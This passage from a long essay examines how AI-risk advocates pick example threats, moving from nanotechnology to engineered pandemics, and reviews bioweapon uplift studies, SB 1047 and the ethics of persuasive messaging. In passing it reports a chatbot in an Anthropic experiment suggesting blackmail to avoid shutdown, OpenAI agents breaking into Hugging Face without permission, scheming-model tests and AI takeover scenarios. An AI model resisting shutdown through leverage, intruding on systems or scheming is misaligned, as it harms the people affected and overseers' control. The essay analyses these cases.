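People outside the movement list the same dangers. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, thinks an AI able to control the physical world would probably see that peaceful coexistence served it better than genocide. In his Noahpinion post *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he returns to a list he made three years earlier of ways the human race could die quickly, starting with nuclear war and bioweapons.

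AI models also became better at biology and hacking, and researchers could measure the improvement. For example, evaluators can measure uplift by comparing how people do on a laboratory procedure with and without a model's help. Nobody can run such a test for nanofactories, since nobody has built one. This is a good explanation for why companies and governments, which were running the tests, came to talk about pathogens. It doesn't explain why Bostrom and Karnofsky described AIs using biological weapons before any chatbot could help with one. It also does little to explain the disease in *AI 2027*, which is far beyond anything evaluators have measured.

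The remaining possibility is that advocates listened to their critics. The best evidence for this is Yudkowsky's explanation that "diamondoid" made people panic about chemistry, but that was a reason for changing a word. No advocate in the table appears to have said that they stopped using nanotechnology because it damaged their credibility. Several did take disbelief into account when choosing how to present the danger, and Karnofsky was already doing so in 2022, more than a year before titotal's post.

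*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) is the most explicit about changing which threat warnings emphasize. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so wrongly dismiss the whole danger. He would rather emphasize the raw power that such a system would give people, and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. This fits the warnings about misuse that spread from 2023. Nielsen also believes that the danger really lies there, so he isn't recommending a softer story for effect. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is important to discuss the risks "in a careful and well-considered manner", which could apply to any mechanism.

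Before changing her message in response to criticism, García Martínez asks how many people have complained and how much she cares about the point. On peripheral matters, she will change course after hearing from a few people. She wants much more evidence before changing the core message, so ControlAI kept the word "extinction" when MPs and staffers told her it would fail. She treats examples as adaptable, writing that an advocate has to judge which of the many they know will work with "this particular person", though she also warns against any message that is inconsistent from one audience to the next. A campaigner following this approach could drop nanomachines after a couple of awkward meetings without seeing it as a concession.

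Dropping nanotechnology scenarios would not have satisfied every critic. Two years after the supposed shift, Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, published *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a long attack on AI speculation. Grba finds the study of existential risk full of "science-fictional tropes", but he also objects that Bostrom takes the possibility of superintelligence for granted, and he sees no reason why a program that pursues a fixed goal would decide by itself to dominate anyone. The means of killing hardly matters to these objections, so replacing nanotechnology with an engineered virus would not answer them.

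### Real incidents in place of imagined ones

Some campaigners had begun to replace scenarios with documented misbehaviour by AI systems before the summer of 2026. García Martínez was already showing lawmakers Apollo Research's tests of scheming models. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described how AI safety groups were sponsoring popular video creators. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The sponsored videos didn't always mention the worst forecasts, and some explained how fast AI was improving or showed existing systems behaving unexpectedly.

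Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. Since then he has moved towards imagined stories about how a superhuman AI might take over the world, because telling stories evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". His example is evidence against the idea that real incidents will replace scenarios.

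Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research group Palisade, uses neither when he talks to strangers in bars and airports. He told the creators that technical terms mean nothing to most people, but that when he says "I think we might all die", they want to hear more. García Martínez advises against opening a meeting with a lawmaker by making this claim without explanation. A stranger in a bar has more time than a lawmaker to ask "how?" and less reason to worry about looking foolish.

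In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission, which gave advocates a much stronger example. Within three months, the breach was appearing in the most prominent warnings. Kokotajlo cited it at the Senate, Engagious put it into its script, and Coxon told the New York City Council that it would have been "a federal felony" for a human. The table has three cyberattack entries from 2024 onwards, and the two that date from after the breach both refer to it.

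The breach can replace only part of the older stories. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI acts against its makers' wishes, gets into outside systems, obtains a weapon and uses it on everyone. Before 2026, advocates had to ask listeners to imagine all of this. Now listeners who called the second step science fiction can look up a public record of agents breaking into another company's systems. They still have to imagine the weapon, because the agents attacked computers and nobody died.

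Other warnings that summer filled the gap with a pathogen. In the same month as the breach, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called AI-designed disease the biggest private fear of the people who run AI companies. In its scenario, while swarms of agents work nonstop, a model trained on biological data proposes candidate pathogens. Somebody makes one with cheap gene-editing tools, and "The pathogen spreads before anyone knows what they're looking at." By the time health systems recognise it, it is much harder to contain than COVID was. Axios then tells readers to follow the argument over AI and cybersecurity, because it illustrates the same race between attackers and defenders.

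The events come in much the same order as in *AGI Ruin*, where an AI designs something, somebody makes it, and it spreads unseen. The design stage and the spread are still imagined, but a reader in July 2026 could now check the claim about swarms of agents against that month's news and compare the ending with an epidemic they had lived through.

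## The credibility costs of bioweapon examples

When advocates describe how AI might kill people, they now mostly cite an engineered disease. This sounds less strange than a nanomachine, but it gives critics more to check, because researchers can test whether a chatbot helps people with the work behind a biological weapon. Several teams have run such tests, and their results have been less alarming than the strongest warnings. The example also draws attention to terrorists, DNA suppliers and death tolls, which are not what people who fear a misaligned AI mainly want to discuss.

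### An exercise without a comparison

In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and got what looked like useful advice within an hour. The journal Science covered the exercise, and the many reports that followed helped bring the subject to the highest levels of government, according to Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Before the Bletchley Park summit, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. President Biden's executive order on AI included a plan to study the danger. No nanotechnology scenario seems to have had a comparable reception.

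Late that year, *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a LessWrong post by 1a3orn, examined the evidence and set two conditions for taking such warnings seriously. First, the AI must provide something people can't easily find elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder, for example, is pointless when any encyclopedia explains it. Second, lack of information must be what holds would-be attackers back. If materials and practical work make up 99.9 percent of the difficulty, a chatbot can remove only the remaining 0.1 percent.

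1a3orn then followed the citations on biological risk in a policy paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, which argued that some AI models will be too dangerous to release openly. Some led to statements by AI companies, which published their conclusions but not their data. Anthropic, for instance, reported that specialists had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, and that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker compared with the internet alone. Other citations led back to the MIT exercise, the study that people cited most often. It couldn't show that chatbots added anything, because no students had tried the same task with only a search engine.

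Two of the people criticised partly agreed. An author of a later study, which also lacked a search-engine group, accepted that the study didn't show existing open models raise the risk from non-experts, but still expected future models to do so. A co-author of the policy paper called the criticism of its biological sources valid. Another commenter thought 1a3orn's phrase "more advocacy than science" was only a little exaggerated, but saw no sign that the field was following a party line.

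Some of the damage reached an organisation that had made none of these claims. 1a3orn pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the papers that looked bad, and asked whether it had overlooked the missing control groups or had paid for footnotes to support a policy it already wanted. In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought this was the most important part of the critique, and wrote that either explanation would suggest the funder didn't deserve the movement's support. The commenter wasn't sure the accusation was right, but objected to passing over it in silence. Critics expect nanomachine scenarios to cause this kind of spillover, but here it came from an example that most people find plausible.

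### Two studies with a control group

In January 2024 two research teams published the comparison that 1a3orn had asked for. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, reported on an experiment in which twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning an attack. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets. The plans made with AI were marginally less viable, as the news site DailyAI reported, and no team produced one that would have worked.

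OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, who worked alone on written questions. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift".

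Neither study settles the question. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin that both tested whether people could plan or find information, not whether they could make anything. Critics argued that OpenAI's result would have been significant without the statistical correction it applied. RAND's experiment was small enough for the choice of participants to matter more than the chatbot. One extra team, whose members knew a lot about language models but had no background in biology or military operations, scored almost twice as high as comparable teams.

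Still, the two studies are good evidence against the charge of propaganda. 1a3orn had complained of research that could only give one result, but these experiments could have embarrassed the people who had raised the alarm, and to some extent did. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* is a forum post by someone who had shared the earlier claims in a newsletter and now thought it important to "boost this negative result". People who publicise evidence against their own earlier claims give listeners a reason to consider them reliable.

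### SB 1047

The weakness of the evidence mattered in California that summer. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most advanced models to take reasonable care that their models didn't cause "critical harm". His office described the bill as protection against automated crime, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and chemical, nuclear or biological weapons. These are all familiar threats, and the list doesn't include nanotechnology.

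Opponents of SB 1047 still called the threat speculative. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, told Wiener there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties or weapons. She wanted attention for harms that had already happened, such as discrimination and misinformation. NetChoice and seven other organisations told Governor Gavin Newsom in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the harms were "entirely theoretical" because nobody had ever used such a model to cause mass casualties.

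The youth group Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, then overstated the evidence. In *Setting the Record Straight*, the group's reply to Lofgren and eight other members of Congress, Sunny Gandhi wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical" and that AI systems "have already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". RAND and OpenAI had published their results seven months earlier, and neither supports so strong a claim. Gandhi argued more soundly in the same letter that society shouldn't wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it, but a legislator who checked the claim about weapons would have had less reason to listen to that argument.

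After Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren praised him and, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data". But the letters also objected to compliance costs, a requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and the effect on open models, and Lofgren thought Congress should deal with the subject. Gandhi cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill. The bioweapon example therefore doesn't seem to have put off the public, but it did give opponents an argument they could support with citations.

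### The trial of 153 novices

Researchers kept disagreeing about the evidence after the veto. For another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held conversations with three models from 2024 and concluded that they could already guide a motivated person through the work. They argued that earlier safety tests put too much weight on practical know-how and so gave a false sense of security. Conversations can show that a model gives accurate instructions, but not how much those instructions would help a beginner.

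The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

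Almost everybody had expected more:

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The experts overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI, which supports a point Lentzos and colleagues made in 2024. They argued that skill in handling living material, learned by long trial and error, is a greater barrier to biological weapons than getting the materials. Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. People who had AI thought less of its help as the weeks went by, while people without it became surer that it would have helped them.

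Yet the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI makes no difference and that it doubles the chance of finishing. Using the completion rates that best fit each possibility, the trial's result is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference. That should raise the person's confidence in no difference from 50 percent to only about 72 percent.

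After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have no effect or a small harmful one, but a much larger benefit is unlikely. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Advocates can fairly say that AI probably gives beginners some help, though the trial didn't prove it.

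In July 2023, Amodei warned senators about biological attacks and gave a timeframe of two or three years. The trial took place two years later and found no clear sign of the change he feared among beginners working without guidance. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of newer models, so the later end of his forecast remains untested.

The public has to rely mostly on developers for information about those models. Companies publish a report on each major model, often called a system card, with the results of safety tests. Hong and colleagues cite reports from 2025 and early 2026 in which models do well on written tests of knowledge, but say such scores may overestimate how much the models help in a real laboratory. Anthropic ran a hands-on study in 2025, but the earlier studies of that kind were short or had ten or fewer participants. Hong and colleagues also warn against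 using their own result to estimate the worst that the most advanced systems could do. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to start giving their biology questions to AI agents that run specialised software for them. If he is right, a trial of chatbots from mid-2025 will soon be a poor guide to the tools people use. An advocate who relies on system cards asks listeners to trust a company about its own product, which 1a3orn objected to in 2023.

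### The human attacker

Uplift studies measure how much an AI helps a person, so they are evidence about misuse. They provide almost no evidence about a superintelligence that designs a disease for its own purposes, because it could hire trained biologists instead of coaching a beginner. A listener who has heard about AI and pathogens may miss this distinction and take the 5.2 percent as an answer to the whole warning.

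The letter from NetChoice and its allies makes this mistake in reverse. It quotes the bill's clause about people who use a model to create a weapon, then responds with a study which found that language models can't learn independently and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". Whether a model can teach itself new skills has little to do with whether it can help a terrorist. Lofgren's letter also confuses misuse with extinction when it says the bill leans towards "hypothetical existential risks", although the harms listed in the bill fall far short of extinction. Advocates who had hoped to keep a modest proposal separate from the stranger argument about extinction failed to do so with these opponents.

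The confusion also affects what people want done. NetChoice and its allies argued that legislation could deal with any misuse by holding "bad actors directly responsible". That makes sense if the threat is a terrorist using AI, but not if it is a misaligned AI, because there would be nobody to prosecute.

Some advocates, including Nielsen, would reply that there is no confusion, because they think misuse is the main danger. Nielsen wants warnings to emphasise the power that AI gives to people. Others can make the AI the attacker, as *AI 2027* did, but no laboratory trial supports that story. The uplift studies are about human attackers, so these advocates are back to asking listeners to imagine something that nobody has measured.

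### Remedies that leave AI alone

A story about disease also suggests solutions that don't involve AI. 1a3orn compared biological weapons with nuclear ones, noting that governments control refined uranium and don't need to censor physics textbooks. By the same logic, a lawmaker might leave AI companies alone and ask DNA synthesis firms to screen their orders. Lentzos and colleagues thought the danger needed a more structured assessment, perhaps from a scientific advisory body under the Biological Weapons Convention.

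These are good ideas, and advocates have no reason to oppose them, but they address only part of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20 percent, and thinks pathogens would be the means in a quarter of those cases, should lower the 20 percent by at most five points if perfect screening became possible, and by less if the AI would find another method. But someone who has heard only about disease may feel that screening solves the whole problem. Nanomachine examples don't have this drawback, since nobody knows of a supplier to regulate.

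The reply to concerns about credibility is that practical remedies attract allies. *Biosecurity and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that much can be done to reduce the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic and that people needn't treat it as a conflict between progress and safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting the federation held in June 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Specialists in AI, biology and technology policy attended from universities, companies and government. An advocate warning about nanofactories would have found it harder to attract them.

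### A death toll that people can weigh

Most warnings about AI and disease describe something much smaller than extinction. *Biosecurity and AI* considers a range from a virus no worse than flu to a pandemic worse than COVID. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID, and the author calls the estimate quite uncertain. That many deaths would be terrible, but they amount to about one person in 80,000 a year.

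When a danger is described as a number of deaths, people can weigh it against lives saved. 1a3orn noted that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and argued that even a hundred such attacks could be worth it if open AI models sped up cures for several cancers. A commenter replied that biosecurity specialists worry about billions of deaths or the end of civilisation, but wasn't sure the specialists were right. The same trade makes little sense for extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from the cures.

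Advocates who want only testing and safeguards can accept the smaller claim, since 100,000 deaths a year would justify a good deal of regulation, but those who want companies to stop building superintelligence need the larger one. Neither the Sable story nor *AI 2027* relies on a single disease to kill everyone.

### The charge of a pretext

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and modify the models. Developers can't recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards, so people worried about biological weapons often want limits on publishing the most capable models. Supporters of open models may see these limits as the real purpose of the warnings.

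1a3orn made the accusation most fully, suggesting that "Ban open source AI" might have been the aim of the policy papers all along. Others on LessWrong said this was unfair to the paper from the Center for the Governance of AI. That paper recommends that developers assess the risks before publishing, and a footnote says it doesn't claim that existing models are already too risky. The later study that 1a3orn criticised for having no search-engine group proposed liability and compulsory insurance for catastrophes, which would make publishing more expensive without banning it. One commenter, whose company uses AI to design drugs, read the whole critique and still leaned towards a ban on powerful open models.

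But the suspicion had some basis in what advocates said. 1a3orn observed that the policy paper's claims about danger concern models that may be far in the future, while its recommendations are for steps to take soon. Another commenter said that a coauthor of the later study had claimed that Meta's 2023 release of Llama 2, an open model, had already harmed everyone on Earth by raising the biological risk. 1a3orn also doubted that any restriction would be temporary, because regulators avoid risk and some campaigners want the limits to tighten over time.

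In Congress, critics of SB 1047 raised the worry about open models without accusing the bill's advocates of bad faith. Lofgren predicted that the bill would lead companies to stop publishing their models, and cited a federal report that advised against restricting open models for now. She accepted that the risks might one day justify restrictions, and told Wiener she was confident he meant well. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that she and seven colleagues then stressed the likely impact on open-source software in a letter to Newsom. So the bioweapon example lost advocates support in Washington, but the accusation of bad faith came mainly from an online forum.

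### Evidence that stays private

Warnings about biological weapons may also give potential attackers ideas. Lentzos and colleagues quote a Vox headline saying ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", which they could have read too. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* says the estimated death toll depends heavily on the number of slightly competent bioterrorists, and mentions how much attention potential terrorists pay to AI. 1a3orn was unimpressed by a similar worry, that chatbots might give people a "fatal perception of ease", since textbooks and online videos could do the same. Biological attacks have been extremely rare, and nobody seems to have shown that publicity about AI has inspired one.

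Concern about publicity does more certain damage to credibility, because it makes researchers hold back details that readers need to check their claims. OpenAI didn't publish its list of tasks, and RAND didn't say which chatbots it had tested. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind some of the research 1a3orn criticised, said that people in the field have often formed their views partly from evidence too dangerous to share. The employee conceded that if someone misread such evidence, outsiders would have trouble finding out. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in reasoning and funding, and should pay critics to work with them.

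Publishing Yudkowsky's nanomachine story gave nobody a weapon, so a chemist could read every step and explain what was wrong with it, as titotal did. Advocates who use pathogens as examples have to leave out the steps that would convince a specialist, and listeners may think they have no evidence. Hong and colleagues found one way around this. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks of publishing their trial and approved it, so anyone can now check how many people finished the tasks. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board: Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, which the AI companies set up.

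## Whether to choose examples by belief or for effect

Advocates lose credibility with some chemists when they use nanomachines as an example, and critics can cite studies against engineered disease, so an advocate may be tempted to pick whichever example listeners accept most readily. Some of the best-known advocates think this habit does more harm than a strange example, because listeners notice it. But only some ways of choosing an example for effect are dishonest.

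### Five acts

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), the philosopher of language Jennifer Saul roughly defines two kinds of deception. A liar knowingly says something false, intending to deceive, while someone who deliberately misleads says something true, intending it to lead the audience to a false belief. Her example of a lie is "I'm an expert on statistics." She could instead mislead people by telling them, truthfully, that she had appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel.

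The remark about the panel would mislead people because listeners assume a speaker is trying to be helpful and infer whatever would make the remark relevant. Philosophers call the inferred message an implicature. Examples carry implicatures too. If someone asks how AI could kill everyone and the speaker describes a virus, the listener will probably infer that the speaker expects AI to use one.

Advocates who choose an example for its effect may be doing any of five things:

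| Act | What the speaker believes | What a listener may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting what one disbelieves | The example is impossible or false | That it is true |
| Choosing among examples one believes | Several are possible, and this one suits the listener | That it is the likeliest |
| Leading with a lesser worry | Another danger matters more | That the lesser worry is the speaker's main reason |
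| Naming a stand-in as a lower bound | An AI could do at least this much | That it is a prediction |
| Giving no mechanism | The danger is real, but the details are unknown or unhelpful | That the speaker has no idea how it could happen |

Asserting something one disbelieves is a lie if the speaker means to deceive. The other four can be honest, depending on whether the speaker wants the listener to reach the wrong conclusion and what the speaker does to prevent it.

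### What advocates have done

No advocate in this dispute appears to have described a way of killing people that they privately thought impossible. Yudkowsky changed "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" in his claim about nanomachines, but he believed both versions, so he wasn't lying, even though the new wording was wrong about biology. It is harder to say whether the change misled anyone. The old word had made people raise the fair objection that nobody knows how to build such a thing, and readers who never see that word may not think of the objection. But Yudkowsky explained the change in a public reply to his critic, which he would hardly have done if he wanted to hide the problem.

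When 80,000 Hours retold the Sable story on video, it chose among examples it believed. AI in Context published a list of the changes, which quotes the book's version of each point with page numbers. Few viewers will read the list, but anyone who suspects that the producers made the story more believable can compare the two versions.

Trippenbach and colleagues give the clearest advice to lead with a lesser worry, though they accept that AI could cause extinction. They say in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Because existential risk came last in their message test, they advise campaigners to begin with worries about jobs and children. They hope these worries will combine into a demand for broad regulation, much as concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". For instance, a law prompted by suicides linked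 to chatbots might require independent audits and testing before release, which would also help prevent catastrophe. They admit that the campaign could stop at age limits for chatbots.

Yudkowsky's label "lower-bound model" signals that his nanomachine story isn't a prediction, but someone who quotes the story can easily leave the label out. In their 2025 book, he and Soares put a similar warning in the story itself. Scott Alexander acknowledged on Astral Codex Ten that they had added "appropriate caveats", but still objected to the plot's details. Such warnings protect a speaker from accusations of misleading people, but they don't make the story more believable.

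ControlAI's campaign statement gives no mechanism, and what it says about experts' warnings is true. A LessWrong commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* described a less defensible case. *AI 2027* describes month by month how an AI kills nearly everyone, but in discussion the people behind it used phrases such as "it could move against humans". Someone who hears only that phrase might imagine a coup.

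García Martínez's rule, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," helps to sort these cases. She argues that an advocate who changes the message to please one party loses the chance to convince that party of the real problem, and loses its trust once the inconsistency becomes obvious. An advocate can still describe bridges to one lawmaker and medicines to another, since either could hear the other's example without feeling deceived. Telling one group that the aim is to protect jobs, and another that it is to prevent extinction, would break the rule.

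She also found that she needed to tailor her message less than she had expected. Before her first meeting she would have predicted large differences between the parties, but party mattered less than whether a lawmaker had studied computer science, had worked on problems such as the environment that require countries to cooperate, or had a child in the technology industry.

### The case for stating one's real view

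The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, has argued most openly against softening the message. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) says it wants governments to stop frontier AI development worldwide. It expects them to do so only if policymakers understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and not to risk credibility by being weird. MIRI decided instead on "telling the truth as we know it".

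MIRI gives three reasons for not softening its message. Many other organisations already offer a milder message, even though many of their employees agree with MIRI in private. Audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. And a compromise message won't motivate measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wants. All three reasons are about effectiveness, and MIRI says it chose its approach because it has "the best chance of real success". It accepts that some people may discount it or stop inviting it for a while, but expects to keep its reputation for being straightforward.

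Soares made a more personal case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published the summer before the book came out. He argued that people who sound ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone teach their listeners to find the belief shameful. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that of superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps beginning within three years.

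His other evidence is the praise for the book. He recalled approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledged that this evidence was selective. Most celebrities the authors emailed without an introduction didn't answer, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. No member of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. British parliamentarians did sign ControlAI's statement, but it only reported what experts had said, whereas the book's title is a prediction that everyone will die.

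One critic in the LessWrong discussion thought the dinner showed which beliefs officials accept, not how advocates should state them. Another pointed out that candour doesn't lead everyone to MIRI's message. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent but thinks a badly designed halt would make things worse can't honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without explaining what kind of halt they want. Soares wasn't asking people to adopt his estimate, but he thought people preoccupied with the difference between 25 and 90 percent often forgot to say that they found the race to superintelligence reckless.

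### The case for the most persuasive true example

Soares's critics rarely defend deception. One, on LessWrong, took him to mean that advocates should always describe an issue as they see it, whatever the listener thinks, and called that strong version of the advice obviously false. Another argued in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that speakers should distinguish claims the audience already accepts from claims it has never considered or already rejects. If a speaker states a contentious claim as if it were obvious, listeners will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and won't feel free to ask for reasons.

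The best argument for choosing examples for effect is that an advocate can't describe all the ways an AI might kill people in a 45-minute meeting, and so has to choose somehow. If all the candidate examples are honest, the advocate may as well use the one that will help this listener understand. A chemistry teacher who explains bonding with magnets to one pupil and with Lego to another isn't deceiving either of them. An advocate who insists on nanomachines because they come to mind first has also made a choice, but without considering the listener.

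A milder message can also achieve something that a candid one would not. One critic thought a stricter version of California's SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and couldn't think of anyone who would have switched to supporting it. Soares had wanted the bill to address extinction explicitly. He recalled saying at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation. He therefore accepted that candour could conflict with effectiveness, at least for that bill, and preferred the longer-term benefit.

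Alexander observed on Astral Codex Ten that both camps sincerely hold their positions and don't want to adjust their message for public relations. "But both sides, coincidentally, think that their message is better PR," he wrote. Moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of messages approved by focus groups. It would be surprising if the message each side believes were also the most effective one for everybody.

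The coincidence is a reason to discount either side's claims about effectiveness, since people who already want to say something have a motive to believe that it works. Both sides also mostly cite their own meetings. An advocate who says "extinction" could check for this bias by deciding in advance whether to drop the word if a good message test went against it. Keeping it would mean the advocate had chosen it by belief rather than for effect. García Martínez comes close to answering this question. She kept the word against advice, partly because leading experts described the danger that way and she didn't want to change their message.

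### Schneider's double bind

Climate scientists had faced this choice decades earlier. One of them, Stephen Schneider, described it in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. Scientists promise to tell the whole truth, he said, including all the doubts and caveats. But they also want to reduce the risk of disaster, which takes public support and therefore news coverage, so they "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

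Schneider (1996) discussed the interview again in the newspaper of the American Physical Society, where the economist Julian Simon had quoted him as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor about the error only after the issue had gone to print. According to Schneider, critics who quoted the real interview almost always left out its last line. He had been complaining about sound bites, and opponents used the complaint as evidence that he recommended exaggeration.

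The episode should worry people who discuss persuasion in public. Schneider hoped scientists would be honest, but seven years later he was still disputing a quotation that made him seem to say the opposite. AI safety advocates often publish such discussions, including message tests, essays on courage and guides to meeting lawmakers. An opponent could quote the advice to start with jobs without the reasons for it.

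Schneider's two solutions were to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to produce a range of written work, from short editorials to books, so that people who want the caveats can find them. MIRI planned something similar to the second in 2024, with a short popular book and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out. The comparison with the chess program Stockfish only partly fits Schneider's advice about metaphors, because it conveys uncertainty about the moves but not about the result. An advocate who puts the risk at 10 percent would need a different metaphor.

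He also urged scientists to tell their audiences that deciding what to do is a value choice, while what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions. He wanted them to make clear which of their probabilities are subjective. Yudkowsky's lower-bound example describes what can happen but not how likely it is.

### Misleading without lying

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that if everything else is equal, misleading someone is no better than lying to them. If she is right, a scientist who misleads people by leaving out doubts does no less wrong, other things being equal, than one who lies. In one case from her book, *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since been killed. Saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true, but the woman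 would die with the same false belief as if the doctor had lied and said "He's fine." Saul makes exceptions for some settings, such as the witness stand and political interviews, where she thinks lying is worse.

Other philosophers disagree with her in opposite directions. Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, argues that misleading is generally worse because it exploits more of the listener's trust. The victim has to accept what the speaker says and then infer something false from it. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, thinks lying is worse because it does more damage to the speaker's credibility. We can still trust a misleader to assert only what he or she believes. Webber puts bullshit (roughly, talk by people who don't care whether it is true) between misleading and lying.

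Webber's distinction helps predict what a campaigner loses by leading with a lesser worry. Suppose voters find out that a campaign about jobs was mainly about extinction. They could still believe its unemployment figures, but they would stop assuming that its stated reasons are its real ones. The model of a source of unknown reliability does not capture this, because it gives each speaker a single level of trust. Bullshit may also be a more realistic danger for advocates than lying. Someone who has seen a virus story work well in meetings can start repeating it without asking whether an AI could carry out the attack.

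Philosophers of science have argued about whether experts owe the public honesty. John's *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. In his view, people who see the mess and disagreement behind a scientific result may wrongly stop believing it. An advocate could similarly argue that if AI really could kill everyone, and the nanomachine story leads people to reject that, then leaving the story out would bring their beliefs closer to the truth.

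Moore (2018) objects that this attitude reflects experts' distrust of the public. He cites a 1961 survey in which about 90 percent of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer, partly from an unsubstantiated fear that patients might kill themselves. Advocates also guess what the public can bear, and can be just as wrong. The MPs and staffers who said nobody would sign a statement about extinction were guessing about their own colleagues.

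Figdor's *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023) uses the case of science journalism to defend sincerity and transparency, and Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* also rejects John's position. Applying that position to AI raises a further problem, because John's argument is most attractive when experts have established a result that the public might reject for bad reasons. Experts disagree widely about extinction from AI, so an advocate who hides the weak points in their case can't be sure of moving listeners towards the truth.

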